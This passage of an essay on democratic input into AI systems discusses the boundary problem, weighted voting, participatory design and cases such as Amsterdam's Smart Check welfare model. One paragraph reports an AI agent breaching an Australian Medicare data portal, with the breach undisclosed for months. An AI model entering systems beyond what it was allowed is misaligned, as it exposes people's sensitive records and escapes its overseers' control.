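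Electing a government may not give claimants a say in how an AI system works, because politicians may never have considered the system. Wielinga and Buijsman cite a study of Dutch municipalities in which civil servants could introduce such systems on their own authority. When that happens, neither the claimants nor anyone they elected has decided how the system should work.

The city council could fix this by voting on the tool, or the welfare office could do so by giving claimants a share in the decision. The argument from coercion supports both options equally. The argument from equal standing gives claimants more reason to want a direct say, because they are a minority whom other voters may resent. San Francisco has tried to combine the two options. Lin describes a city ordinance that banned facial recognition in policing and called for meaningful public input, given significant weight,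 before the city acquires or uses surveillance technology.

Hospital scores are a more mixed case. Holm, whose view Wielinga and Buijsman reject, argues that accuracy and fairness alone determine whether an algorithm that helps decide which patients to refer is legitimate. This is plausible if everyone agrees on the purpose of a referral, such as finding people with cancer. A patient with cancer then has a strong claim to a test that finds it, but hardly any claim to help write the algorithm.

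Holm's argument is much weaker for the UK liver score, because younger and older patients disagree about what the score should achieve. Doctors can't use their medical training to settle whether the score should count survival beyond five years, and a patient who dislikes the answer can't join another national list. Patients therefore seem to have a strong right to a say in choices like the five-year limit, but a weak one in the statistical work of predicting how long someone will survive.

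The double-booking clinic has a better case for deciding alone if its patients can easily go elsewhere. Those patients may still have a right to know about the double-booking and to complain.

### Whether people can leave a chatbot instead

A company that makes a chatbot can also argue that users who dislike the rules in its specification can choose another chatbot. Steingrüber and Baum take this argument seriously. They say that anyone who claims such rules need democratic approval must show that the rules coerce users, that the coercion would otherwise be unjustified, that a democratic process could justify it, and that experts could not deal with the problem in some other way.

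They think a chatbot's rules, like those of the shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat, don't coerce anyone who can easily use something else. A government could therefore deal with coercion by making sure that people can always choose among several AI models with different values, and leave each company's experts to write its rules.

For this to work, the alternatives have to differ in ways that matter to the user. Ten chatbots that all refuse to discuss the same medical treatment give a patient no more choice than one. Steingrüber and Baum therefore call for safeguards against models that are too similar as well as against monopolies. Users also have to be able to switch, which may be hard for someone whose employer requires a particular chatbot, or whose records and working habits depend on it. Competition can make it unnecessary for a company's users to vote on its specification,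 but only if a regulator or legislature enforces these conditions, and the public will need some control over that body.

Users' freedom to stop using a chatbot answers some arguments for giving them a say better than others. It meets the objection that they are coerced, and it makes the company less like a superior whom they have to obey. But it doesn't give them the reasons that Forst thinks they are owed, or any share of control over the chatbots that other people use.

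This last point matters most to people who are harmed by a chatbot they don't use. Suppose a man asks chatbots to help him track down a former partner who has moved to get away from him. The more chatbots he can choose from, the more likely he is to find one that helps. Her safety depends on the rules of whichever chatbot he picks, and she can't avoid those rules by switching to another chatbot because she isn't the customer.

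## Who counts as harmed, and who may speak for them

The company that writes a chatbot's rules has never heard of the woman whose former partner is using the chatbot to find her. Yet anyone who wants harmed people to help write success criteria has to say who those people are before the criteria exist.

### Why nobody can list the affected people in advance

Suppose a welfare office plans to buy a fraud detector and wants to consult the people it will affect. A detector that treats irregular income as suspicious will flag many self-employed claimants, while one that looks for several claims from one address will flag people in shared housing. The office can't tell which group to invite until it has chosen what the detector looks for, but that choice is what it wanted to consult them about. A vote on whom to include doesn't help, because someone would first have to decide who votes in it.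 Political theorists call this the boundary problem.

The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that it is incoherent to give a say only to those a decision actually affects, and that everyone it could possibly affect should have one. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, explains why this includes nearly everybody. Any money or time spent on one project could have gone to another. The price of a fraud detector could have paid for vaccines abroad, so the purchase could affect children there too. Goodin accepted the result, which he described as giving "virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". He granted that this was impractical, but wanted institutions that came as close to it as possible.

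Lagerspetz objects that an ideal without boundaries can't help anyone draw them. If a world vote on the fraud detector is impossible, a national vote isn't necessarily the next best option, since a vote among one city's claimants might be better. Goodin also thought it harmless to include people with nothing at stake, because they would abstain or vote at random and cancel one another out. Lagerspetz replies that people also vote out of prejudice or on mistaken ideas of their interests. If 1,000 claimants shared a vote with a million residents who had almost nothing at stake, the result would depend on what those residents think of people on benefits.

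Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, proposes a narrower test for companies, charities and public agencies as well as legislatures. Under this test, people should be able to influence an organisation if and only if its decisions "regularly or deeply" affect their important interests. The test doesn't apply to private individuals, so it avoids the philosopher Robert Nozick's objection to the broader principle, that four men who propose to the same woman would all get a vote on whom she marries.

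Fung also doesn't require a complete list of affected people at the start. If one town's power plant begins to poison the town next door, the neighbours gain a claim to influence. The welfare office could begin with its current claimants and add other people as it learns whom the detector affects. This works well when mistakes are small and reversible, but it doesn't help a claimant who loses her home before the office notices. Geurts, Vanacken and Rovelo Ruiz (2026) warn that AI developers often bring people in only after setting a system's key boundaries, when the most important choices may be hard to undo.

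For Fung, influence includes more than votes and meetings. Workers can influence their wages by bargaining or by electing politicians who raise the minimum wage. They also have influence if generous benefits make it easier to turn down a bad job, or if social norms make employers ashamed to underpay. This makes the principle easier to satisfy, perhaps too easy, because a company could claim that people it never consulted influence it through public opinion. Fung accepts that influence is democratic only if it reaches some threshold and people share it fairly, but doesn't say where the threshold is.

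### People whom the rules bind

The all-subjected principle gives a vote to everyone whom a law would bind. Its supporters like it partly because it seems to include roughly the people who can already vote. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find that even its best version has serious problems. In a 2022 draft of the article, they ask whether only polluters should vote on a pollution law, since the law binds them and not the people who drink the polluted water.

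The principle isn't always narrow either. American law forbids anyone in the world to give material support to terrorists, so by this principle everyone should have a vote on that law. Goodin and Arrhenius suggest treating subjection to a law as one of several relevant ways of being affected by it.

The principle has the same problem with AI. Beckman (2022), in *Three Conceptions of Law in Democratic Theory*, argues that "law" should cover the rules of any institution that has procedures for making them and a body that settles what they are. That could include a company's rules for its staff and perhaps a chatbot's terms of use. The chatbot's users would then have a claim to help write the terms. Those users would include the man looking for his former partner, but not the former partner herself.

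### Giving more say to those with more at stake

If nearly everyone has some stake in a decision, one solution is to give more votes to the people it affects more. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend this idea with an example of three people and three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to a different person, who wants it, and barely matters to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one, and everyone loses on the question they care about most. If the stakes in each proposal are 8, 1 and 1, and votes are proportional to them, every proposal passes by eight to two. Angell and Huseby think this gives people more control over their own lives.

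Weighting votes by stake helps less when a small group faces a large one. Suppose ten patients each have a stake of 8 in ending double-booking, and a hundred others each have a stake of 1 in keeping it. The ten lose by 100 to 80. That is closer than the 100 to 10 they would lose by with equal votes, but double-booking continues and they still have to wait.

The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey also want votes to reflect stakes. According to Angell and Huseby, the pair's proposal measures stakes in terms of social justice and gives more weight to people who have less than justice requires. This would help poor claimants outvote comfortable taxpayers. But voters disagree about what justice requires, and Angell and Huseby object that the proposal settles that question before anyone votes. It could also give a slightly disadvantaged person with little at stake more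 votes than a better-off person whose whole future depends on the result.

Weighted voting has a poor history. Lagerspetz recounts that Prussia divided its voters into three classes by the tax they paid, which let a wealthy minority dominate. Defenders of such systems, Lagerspetz adds, argued that public decisions affected the rich more. Angell and Huseby reply that having more money at stake doesn't mean having a stronger interest. Poor people who may lose a place central to their way of life can have more at stake than a billionaire with an investment there.

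That seems right, but someone still has to measure the stakes. Lagerspetz points out that politics consists largely of arguments about which interests a decision affects, how much, and how to balance them. A welfare office that weighted claimants' votes on its fraud score by their stakes would first need a way to score those stakes, and would face the same question about who should design it.

### Whether a company may leave outsiders out

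A company might avoid these difficulties by letting only its employees decide. William Chan, who leads a Cambridge course on AI and democratic values (Cambridge Advance Online, *Dr William Chan*), defends a version of this approach in *The boundary problem of democratising AI in the workplace* (2026). Chan doesn't object to companies asking outsiders for advice, but thinks outsiders need not have an equal say in designing AI or overseeing it internally.

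Chan gives several reasons not to give outsiders the same votes as employees. Employees share interests and a culture, which helps them understand one another instead of each voting selfishly. They also have to obey the company's managers, at least if they need the job, while outsiders are only affected by what the company does. It is also unclear whether equal votes for outsiders would improve decisions, since they know less about the company and can learn about AI in other ways.

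Shared interests are a good reason to let employees settle how they work together, but not to let them judge the harm their product does to other people, since everyone who builds a fraud detector may share an interest in selling it. The argument about obedience has a similar weakness. An engineer has to meet her manager's deadlines, but it is a welfare claimant whose rent may depend on the detector's threshold. The claimant also has less chance of finding another welfare office than the engineer has of finding another job.

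Chan's point about knowledge is stronger. The blind people who knew that a braille notetaker doesn't need a visual display could correct a checklist without a vote on anyone's research budget. But Chan considers only two possibilities: a modest advisory role, which companies already offer, and authority equal to employees'. A company could also give claimants a binding vote only on the threshold. Outsiders may have a right to more than an advisory role, even if they have no right to equal authority over everything.

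Chan also thinks the debate about outsiders distracts from the bigger problem that employees who raise ethical concerns have little power. Large technology companies have laid off many of their responsible-AI staff, and leaders who ignore their own experts are unlikely to listen to outsiders. Chan therefore wants more democratic workplaces, but concedes that a democratic workforce might unanimously choose profit over safety, and so thinks the state must also control technology firms. State control would give outsiders power over a firm as citizens, but only if they live in the country that controls it.

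### Being worse off and being wronged

People are worse off when they lose something they would otherwise have had. Someone wrongs them by denying them what they are owed, such as privacy or a fair hearing. A runner who loses a fair race is worse off than if she had won, but nobody has wronged her. A landlord who secretly reads a tenant's letters wrongs the tenant, even if he never uses what he learns and she is no worse off.

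People count as harmed if they are worse off, even if they have no grounds for complaint. Suppose the welfare office's detector catches a man who claims for three children he doesn't have. It correctly turns down a woman who earns slightly too much to qualify. It wrongly flags a mother, and the office stops her payments for two months. The office also dismisses a caseworker who used to check claims by hand. All four are worse off than they would have been without the detector.

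| | Wronged? | Claim to a say in the criteria | What an appeal can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | Not if the penalty is fair | The same as other claimants, but his wish to cheat doesn't count | Correct the facts or reduce the penalty |
| Applicant rightly refused | Not by the refusal, though perhaps by the income limit | The same as other claimants | Check that the office applied the limit correctly |
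| Innocent mother | Yes, if the office could reasonably have avoided it | Strong, especially over the threshold | Restore her payments |
| Dismissed caseworker | Only if the office broke its obligations to staff | Weak, though she has useful knowledge | Challenge the dismissal, but not the score |

Angell and Huseby assume that any reasonable version of the all-affected principle must disregard offensive interests, such as an interest in harming others. That rules out the fraudster's interest in getting away with fraud, but not his interest in a proportionate penalty. The office also can't keep fraudsters out of a consultation on the criteria, because it has to invite claimants in general and doesn't yet know which of them are fraudsters.

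The applicant's appeal should fail because the office applied the limit correctly. If she thinks the limit is too low, she needs a say in the criteria or a vote in electing the legislature that set them. Being refused doesn't give her a greater claim to either than other people who might apply.

The office wrongs the mother it falsely flagged if it stops her money without checking, or if it could easily have avoided the mistake and has no good reason not to. A false alarm alone doesn't prove that anyone wronged her, since every detector makes mistakes. Suppose 100,000 people claim benefits and 1,000 of them are cheating. At a low threshold, the detector catches 900 cheats and wrongly flags 2% of the honest claimants, or 1,980 people. At a higher threshold, it catches 700 cheats and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest claimants, or 495 people. Raising the threshold therefore lets another 200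 cheats escape and spares 1,485 honest people. A right of appeal isn't enough for the mother, because an appeal can restore her payments but doesn't change the threshold, which determines how many honest people have to appeal.

The caseworker may have lost more than the mother, so the size of the loss can't explain why the mother has the stronger claim over the criteria. *Equity Social Justice and the All Affected Principle* bases inclusion on people's essential interests in developing themselves and directing their own lives, and a job can matter to those interests as much as a benefit payment. The mother's claim is stronger because the criteria judge her, whereas the caseworker lost her job because the office automated it. By Fung's test, the caseworker should have some influence over her employer, perhaps through a union that negotiates redundancy terms. The office would also be wise to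 ask her about the criteria, because she knows which honest mistakes look like fraud.

Lagerspetz defends only a right to be heard for most people whom an organisation significantly affects. They may be entitled to information, a chance to present their case, or an appeal, but an equal vote needs further justification. In the mother's case, the state's power to cut off her income could be that justification.

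### People who can't take part or whom nobody can identify

Infants can't speak for themselves, but the eighth-graders who corrected a language model's labels could. Children can often describe what a system does to them before they can judge whether its benefits to others are worth it. Parents usually speak for them on such questions, but a parent who wants software to read a teenager's messages has a different interest from the teenager.

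People who don't exist yet can't appoint anyone to speak for them. Lagerspetz concludes that appointing a guardian for future generations may lead to better decisions but isn't a way for them to take part. But most of next year's liver patients are alive today and don't know that they will need a transplant. An organisation can consult members of the public as possible future patients. Current patients are a less reliable substitute, since they have a reason to favour rules that help people already on the waiting list.

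An AI agent can also affect people who have nothing to do with its maker. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). People whose data lay behind the portal were at risk whether or not they were OpenAI customers. OpenAI couldn't have invited them in advance to help set limits on its agents, because it didn't know an agent would access the portal.

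The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Perhaps few of these people ended up worse off, but a breach can wrong people even if they lose nothing, as the landlord wrongs his tenant.

A company can foresee that an agent with internet access might get into somebody's records, even if it can't foresee whose. A privacy regulator or a patients' organisation could therefore represent people with sensitive records when the company decides what its agents must never do. After a breach, the people affected have a claim to redress for any loss and to be told promptly, since a seat on a committee would be little use to them if they didn't know the breach had happened.

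### Who authorises a spokesperson

Lagerspetz thinks representation counts as participation only when people can authorise their representative, as union members do when they elect an officer whom they can later vote out. A "community representative" picked by a company may give excellent advice, but the community hasn't authorised her and can't dismiss her.

Fung argues that campaigners can give people some influence without strictly representing them. For example, a group campaigning for Africans with AIDS would probably adopt different goals if those people had different interests. But the people it speaks for may find it hard to make the group listen. Fung describes a study by Schmitz, Raggo and Bruno-van Vijfeijken in which leaders of international charities said they should be accountable to the people they help, but were in practice accountable mainly to donors and board members.

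Even so, organisations can sustain campaigns that few patients could manage alone. PSC Support objected to the liver score's five-year limit in 2015 and was still pressing for change ten years later. But it speaks for people with one disease, many of them young, and older patients competing for the same livers would need someone else to represent them. Individual patients have no donors to please and can describe their own lives, but two or three of them can't show how much a group disagrees. The disabled people who marked ableist language in stories, for example, disagreed a great deal. A company that consults an organisation should therefore ask what the minority said and how the organisation found out its members' views.

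In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Alcoff argues that a speaker's social position affects what her words mean and how people receive them. Alcoff discusses Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote first-person accounts of the lives of Native women. Some Native writers asked her to move aside because they thought readers would listen to her and buy her books instead of theirs, though they didn't doubt her intentions.

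Alcoff thinks people may sometimes speak for others, because a rule against it would let influential people stay silent about others' suffering. She asks those who want to speak for others to consider their motives, how their position shapes what they say, whom they answer to, and what effect their words will have. An ethicist about to tell a company's board how benefit claimants feel might ask herself whether she could have brought a claimant.

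### Language models as stand-ins

It would be cheaper for the company to ask a language model to answer as a claimant would. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues tested how well a model can imitate particular individuals. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer survey questions as that person. The participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart, because people don't always give the same answers. The model's answers matched their first answers 85% as well as their own second answers did. With only demographic facts, such as age and race, the figure was about 71%. The best imitations therefore depended on long interviews with real people, which a company would be trying to avoid.

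Models do worse when given only a label such as "a blind person". In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 identities. For several groups, the models' answers resembled outsiders' guesses about the group more than its members' own answers. The models' answers also varied less than people's, so a company that relied on them would underestimate disagreement within a group.

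These models are now old, and newer ones may be better at imitating people. If the problem with simulations is that they make errors, better imitation would make them more useful. A welfare office could use a simulation to find confusing questions on a form before asking claimants to spend an afternoon on it. The office would still need to check the simulated answers against real claimants' answers, especially for groups that have written little online.

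On the entitlement reading, greater accuracy makes no difference. Even a model that predicts a claimant's opinion perfectly gives her no control over what the office does with the prediction. She hasn't authorised the model to speak for her and may not know it exists. The office can change the prompt if it dislikes the simulated claimant's answers, but a real claimant can refuse to take part or go to a newspaper.

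## What counts as being included: consultation, shared control and the power to refuse

A list of who came to the meetings doesn't establish that a framework included anyone, because inclusion also depends on what those people could have changed. A welfare office may buy the same fraud detector whether or not a claimant takes part in its consultation. If she does take part, the office may also announce that claimants helped to choose it.

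### From union bargaining to focus groups

Participatory design, in which designers work with the people who will use a system or be subject to it, grew out of Scandinavian campaigns for workplace democracy. Unions wanted their members to have a say in the computer systems employers were bringing in. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, stress that the unions gave the method its force. UTOPIA, a 1980s project that designed computer tools with graphic workers, produced a legal agreement backed by union authority. An employer who ignored the workers' requests would have faced an organisation that it didn't control and that could call a strike.

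American companies took up the method for a different reason. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) explain in *Power to the People?* that makers of office technology used it in the 1970s and 1980s to get better products in less time and at lower cost. Customers gained something, but the people who helped with the design didn't necessarily benefit and were very unlikely to gain any power. A company that asks typists what annoys them about a word processor will probably make a better one, but the typists still can't stop their employer from using it to count their keystrokes.

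Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks forms of participation by how much power they give people. It came out of disputes over the redevelopment of American cities, but its eight rungs also fit the double-booking clinic.

| Arnstein's group | Rungs | What they would mean at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Nonparticipation | Manipulation, therapy | Managers put patients on a committee to win them over, or coach them to mind waiting less |
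| Tokenism | Informing, consultation, placation | Managers explain the tool, ask for opinions or let patients advise, then decide alone |
| Citizen power | Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Managers and patients decide together, patients hold most of the votes, or patients run the booking system |

The ladder shows that a clinic can hold many meetings without giving patients any power. It is less useful when people have a lot of power over one decision and none over another. Patients might control the wording of reminder messages but have no influence over whether the clinic double-books. A success criterion involves at least six choices, from the value it serves to who judges the result, so the same patients could be on a different rung for each.

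*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane and colleagues, 2020) warns against participation-washing, the use of token participation to make a decision already taken look legitimate. It distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the distinction. People whose data a company uses to train a model, without consent or pay, participate only by doing some of the work. A focus group that meets once to discuss its preferences is a consultation. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship that benefits both sides, in which a community helps to decide whether to build a model and how.

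A company could use the broadest of these meanings to claim that everyone who has ever posted online took part in making its chatbot. Birhane and colleagues argue that people have to know they are participating, which is a good reason to reject that claim.

### How much control participants usually get

Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) analysed recent research papers (80, according to Suresh and colleagues) and interviewed 12 AI researchers and practitioners for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*. Pandey and Saxena report that most of the projects were consultative. Participants mainly commented on specific details of a system and rarely took part in the main design decisions.

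A later review, *Participatory AI Justice in HCI* (Lupetti, Zaga and Cila, 2026), looked at research explicitly about justice, where one would expect more sharing of power. It selected 26 of 202 articles on participatory AI. In ten of these, researchers and participants exchanged information to guide a design. In three, participants gave feedback on specific points, and in one they tested a system. In five, researchers tried to share power equally or argued for doing so. Many of the 26 articles were mainly theoretical, so even fewer projects put equal partnership into practice. Participants rarely came from community-run organisations, although these are better placed than individuals to refuse or negotiate.

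More encouragingly, 18 of the 26 articles focused on the stage at which people define the problem, when it is still easy to change the goal or drop the project.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) reports very different results from the other reviews. Of the 131 participatory AI projects in its atlas, 39 were community-led and only six were public consultations. People took part in evaluation in 57 projects and in training the model in 16. But the atlas includes only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, which excludes much of what the other reviews criticise. It therefore shows that shared control is possible, but not how common it is. It also shows that people without technical training more often help to set goals and judge results than build models.

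Researchers also have power over who takes part. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined 37 projects and found that researchers usually did the recruiting and tended to recruit people who would use the system or label its data. Some projects left out people who were hard to involve or less directly connected to the system, such as patients when the tool was for healthcare workers, even though those patients may have had more at stake than any of the participants.

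### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did much more than most cities to consult the people its software would assess. In 2019 its welfare department began work on Smart Check, a model to select benefit applications for investigation. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts the project, drawing on a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the journalists' organisation Lighthouse Reports.

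Investigators in Amsterdam can demand bank records and visit applicants at home, and more than half of their investigations of applications found nothing wrong. The city hoped that Smart Check would help it investigate fewer people and find more errors. It also knew that a national scheme to catch childcare benefit fraud had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, and that the Dutch government had resigned over it in 2021.

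In autumn 2021 the team presented Smart Check to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who represented them. The members still opposed it after two more meetings, and in March 2022 they wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". They argued that running an algorithm on everyone's data was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a research site that hosts the city's account, they also objected that using age as a risk factor was discriminatory, and that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

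The team removed age and some other variables, took more care over personal data, and continued the project. The final model used 15 variables, including an applicant's assets and previous benefits, but not gender or nationality. An application that scored above 0.56 would go to an employee, who would check whether it needed investigation. In its Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city stressed that the algorithm only gave advice and that a person made every final decision.

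The city also had to decide what would count as fair. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows that the choice of measure determined which group the model was biased against. In testing, the city's first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. The city compared the share of each group wrongly flagged, and by that measure the model was biased against foreigners. But among the people it flagged, the model was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the others, so by that measure it was biased against the Dutch. Officials chose the first measure because a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and they wanted to spread that burden evenly.

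They then adjusted the training data until the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants about equally often. This made the model less fair to full-time parents, who were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged.

In spring and summer 2023 the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Accounts of the results differ.

| | openresearch.amsterdam | Lighthouse Reports |
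|---|---|---|
| Finding applications that needed investigation | The model appeared to do better than the old method | It did hardly any better, and investigations increased |
| False alarms | Fewer than before | Too many, probably because the threshold was too low |
| Bias | The analysis was inconclusive | Women were 22% more likely than men to face a false alarm, and Dutch applicants more likely than others |

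The journalists' claims are easier to check because they published their figures and code, though they had to rely on totals calculated by the city, since privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records. The disagreement over accuracy may come partly from the lack of a clear comparison. Lighthouse Reports' analysis says the model replaced the caseworkers' first check during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications, but the Pulitzer Center story says a person also reviewed each application. The two accounts of bias are easier to reconcile. The model flagged only some applications, so a 22% gap could be partly chance, and the city could reasonably have called its analysis inconclusive.

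In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city couldn't be sure that the model didn't discriminate. An outside adviser, Hans de Zwart, had recommended this earlier that month. The elected city council agreed the following April. Its members had learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start, and one, Elisabeth IJmker, thought the city was informing them rather than asking.

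openresearch.amsterdam concludes that citizen participation was crucial, and notes that the elected council's concerns echoed the Participation Council's. That is fair as far as the variables go. But the Participation Council had also said that the city shouldn't build Smart Check, and the city built it. The alderman stopped it 20 months later because of what the pilot found. If the pilot had found no bias, the project would probably have continued, even though the objection to processing everyone's data to catch 3% of applicants would have been just as strong. Some of the team wanted another year of testing as it was.

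The Participation Council didn't last much longer than Smart Check. In January 2024 the city council repealed the ordinance that had set it up. The official notice, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), says the council did this because an evaluation had found that the system wasn't working properly, and doesn't mention Smart Check. While officials prepared a replacement, they would consult organisations that represented claimants, but no ordinance would govern how they did so.

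### The legibility trap

Pandey and Saxena argue that consultation often changes little because of how agencies record it. An agency that has to prove it consulted people needs records, such as attendance figures and lists of concerns, and it usually decides what to record before anyone has spoken. A request to remove a variable fits these categories easily, but a demand not to build the system is left out or listed as one more "concern". Pandey and Saxena call this the legibility trap, drawing on the political scientist James Scott's argument that states simplify what they govern in order to administer it. Even an official acting in good faith would leave out the same things if they used the same categories.

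They looked for it in 22 documents about three American systems. Since 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a tool to score families' risk of child maltreatment whenever someone calls the county's hotline about them. The county wrote that community engagement had been a priority and that it had held six meetings about the project. But the outside participants it listed were child welfare staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge, and no document names a family as a participant.

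People at these meetings asked whether the tool would collect new data about families, and presenters said it would use only data the county already had. In separate research, affected families raised a more basic objection, that the tool treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting. Pandey and Saxena found no official document that considered this objection. The county's ethical review approved the tool largely because it was the most accurate one available, but that doesn't answer someone who thinks the county shouldn't score poor families at all.

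Detroit's police bought facial recognition software in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. They bought it for use with Project Green Light, a network of cameras across the city. Opponents organised, and in September 2020 they spoke at the meeting where the council would vote on extending the contract. Tawana Petty, one of the organisers, said the city was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate replied that victims of crime wanted every available tool, and the council extended the contract.

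Pandey and Saxena think the council turned Petty's point about race into a preference that other people's preferences could outweigh. A simpler explanation is that the council understood her and disagreed, since a person can be heard and still lose a vote. But Tate's reason, at least as recorded, doesn't answer what she said, because a victim of crime may want the police to have every tool and still want to know why Detroit uses one that other cities have rejected.

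Detroit passed an ordinance in 2021 that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police adopt new surveillance technology. The police can skip the vote in "exigent circumstances", a term the ordinance leaves them to define. Petty expected them to use this exception repeatedly.

Oakland, California, set up a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016, after residents campaigned against a surveillance centre at the city's port. The city's surveillance ordinance requires the City Council to consider the commission's recommendation before it approves any new surveillance technology. The council must also find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil liberties will be protected.

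According to Pandey and Saxena, Oakland had four things the others lacked. The law provided for binding refusal before any particular consultation began. The commission was independent of the police. The police had to justify the technology, so residents didn't have to prove it was harmful. And the city had to report on its use every year. All four existed because residents had organised to get them into law, much as Scandinavian workers had relied on their unions.

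Oakland's elected City Council could issue a binding refusal, but the commission could only recommend, so residents had a guaranteed hearing but no veto. Oakland's ordinance also has an exception for exigent circumstances, so a loophole alone can't explain why Detroit did worse.

Even in Oakland, the police didn't always cooperate. A 2021 lawsuit alleged that they and the City Attorney's Office had broken the ordinance by withholding documents the commission asked for. The commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff to follow up on its requests.

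Documents can't show everything that happened at a meeting. A parent in Allegheny County may have spoken as a member of an advocacy group, or an official may have changed the tool after a conversation that nobody wrote down. Documents also can't establish that Oakland's four conditions caused its better record, since the city had experienced campaigners and lawyers too. Pandey and Saxena chose the three cases to illustrate different forms of the trap, and they didn't measure whether Oakland's residents ended up less closely watched or safer. They say a public AI system would refute their argument if a well-run design process gave a community real control over it without any outside legal authority. They found no such case in the research they reviewed.

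Amsterdam poses a different problem for the theory. The city states plainly in its own account that the Participation Council wanted the project stopped, but the pilot went ahead because nobody had to act on that demand. This suggests that the Participation Council's lack of power did more damage than the way officials kept records. Better records help if someone outside the agency, such as a court or an elected council, can use them to overrule it.

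### Four tests of real input

The cases suggest four questions to ask when an organisation says that it included people.

1. Could what they said have changed the success criteria?
2. Could the answer have been no?
3. Did the organisation have to give reasons for rejecting what they said?
4. Could they do anything if the organisation broke its promises?

Amsterdam's Participation Council had less say over the success criteria than it first appears. It changed which facts the model could use, but officials chose the measure of fairness, and neither account suggests that the council helped set the threshold. The fairness measure and the threshold determined who would face a needless investigation, and how many people would. A claimant might reasonably have cared more about moving the threshold than about removing a variable.

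An organisation can announce before a consultation which decisions are still open. If the clinic has already signed a five-year contract for its booking tool, its managers should say so and ask patients only about what can still change, such as how many double bookings to allow in a day. The consultation would still be limited, but it wouldn't be participation-washing, because the managers wouldn't be pretending that patients had chosen the tool.

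People other than those affected can hold the power to refuse. In Oakland it belongs to elected politicians, who have to hear from the commission first. To meet this test, someone other than the developer must be able to stop the project before the developer has spent so much that stopping seems wasteful. Amsterdam's elected council could have had this power if officials had told it about Smart Check in 2021. By 2023 the city had spent years on the model, and it later put the total cost at around €535,000.

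Reasons are the easiest of the four to fake, because an office can have a language model write a polite reply to every comment. A reason is worth more when it responds to the actual objection and someone independent can reject it. To meet this standard, Amsterdam would have had to explain why catching the 3% justified processing everyone else's data, not just report that it had removed age from the model. Forst thinks people are owed something close to this, but the test is useful even to someone who cares only about results, because an official who has to answer an objection may discover that it is right.

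A remedy helps people enforce the other tests. Oakland's campaigners could sue because the ordinance imposed duties on the city, while the families in Allegheny County had no comparable rule to rely on. As with the mother whom the fraud detector wrongly flagged, people need a way to reopen the criteria as well as a right to appeal, perhaps through a review that starts automatically when false alarms exceed an agreed level.

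Few systems need to pass all four tests in full. A clinic whose patients can easily go elsewhere may only need to let them comment and give them an honest reply, but a welfare office should have to pass all four.

### What taking part costs

Lupetti and colleagues note that participation brings extra work and emotional strain, often to people with little time to spare. Amsterdam paid members of its Participation Council a monthly allowance, but many organisations expect people to help for nothing. One researcher interviewed by Kim and colleagues said that community organisations need money to pay for staff time and project coordination, as well as to pay participants. Without that money, a small charity that sends someone to twelve meetings about an algorithm has less time for the people it serves.

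Evaluating a model can also be unpleasant. Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024) point out in *Provocation* that many projects show people demeaning or psychologically harmful AI-generated content about their own group and ask them what is wrong with it. A disabled person who rates a hundred insulting pictures of disabled people in an afternoon suffers, in concentrated form, the harm that the project is supposed to prevent.

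Dalal and colleagues also imagine Thuy, a Vietnamese activist who labels photographs of her country's cultural artefacts for a technology company. The company pays her once, improves its image generator and puts it behind a paywall. Her neighbours then have to pay for a product she helped improve, and textbook publishers who used to hire Vietnamese advisers use the generator instead. The opposite could happen if accurate pictures increased interest in Vietnamese culture. Even so, a single fee may be poor payment for knowledge that the company will sell for years. The company could offer a share of the revenue, free access or some control over how it uses the photographs.

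Organisations sometimes waste participants' contributions. Three of the five researchers whom Kim and colleagues interviewed said that nonprofit partners were no longer using the algorithms built for them, though some partners had gained in other ways, such as funding or better data collection. After years of campaigning in Detroit, the organiser Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena argue that asking people to testify again and again without answering them is a harm in itself, because it wears down their belief that they can address their government. Petty's experience can't show how common this is, but it suggests that a long consultation that gives participants no power may be worse than none. An office that has already made up its mind would do better to say so than to take up people's time.

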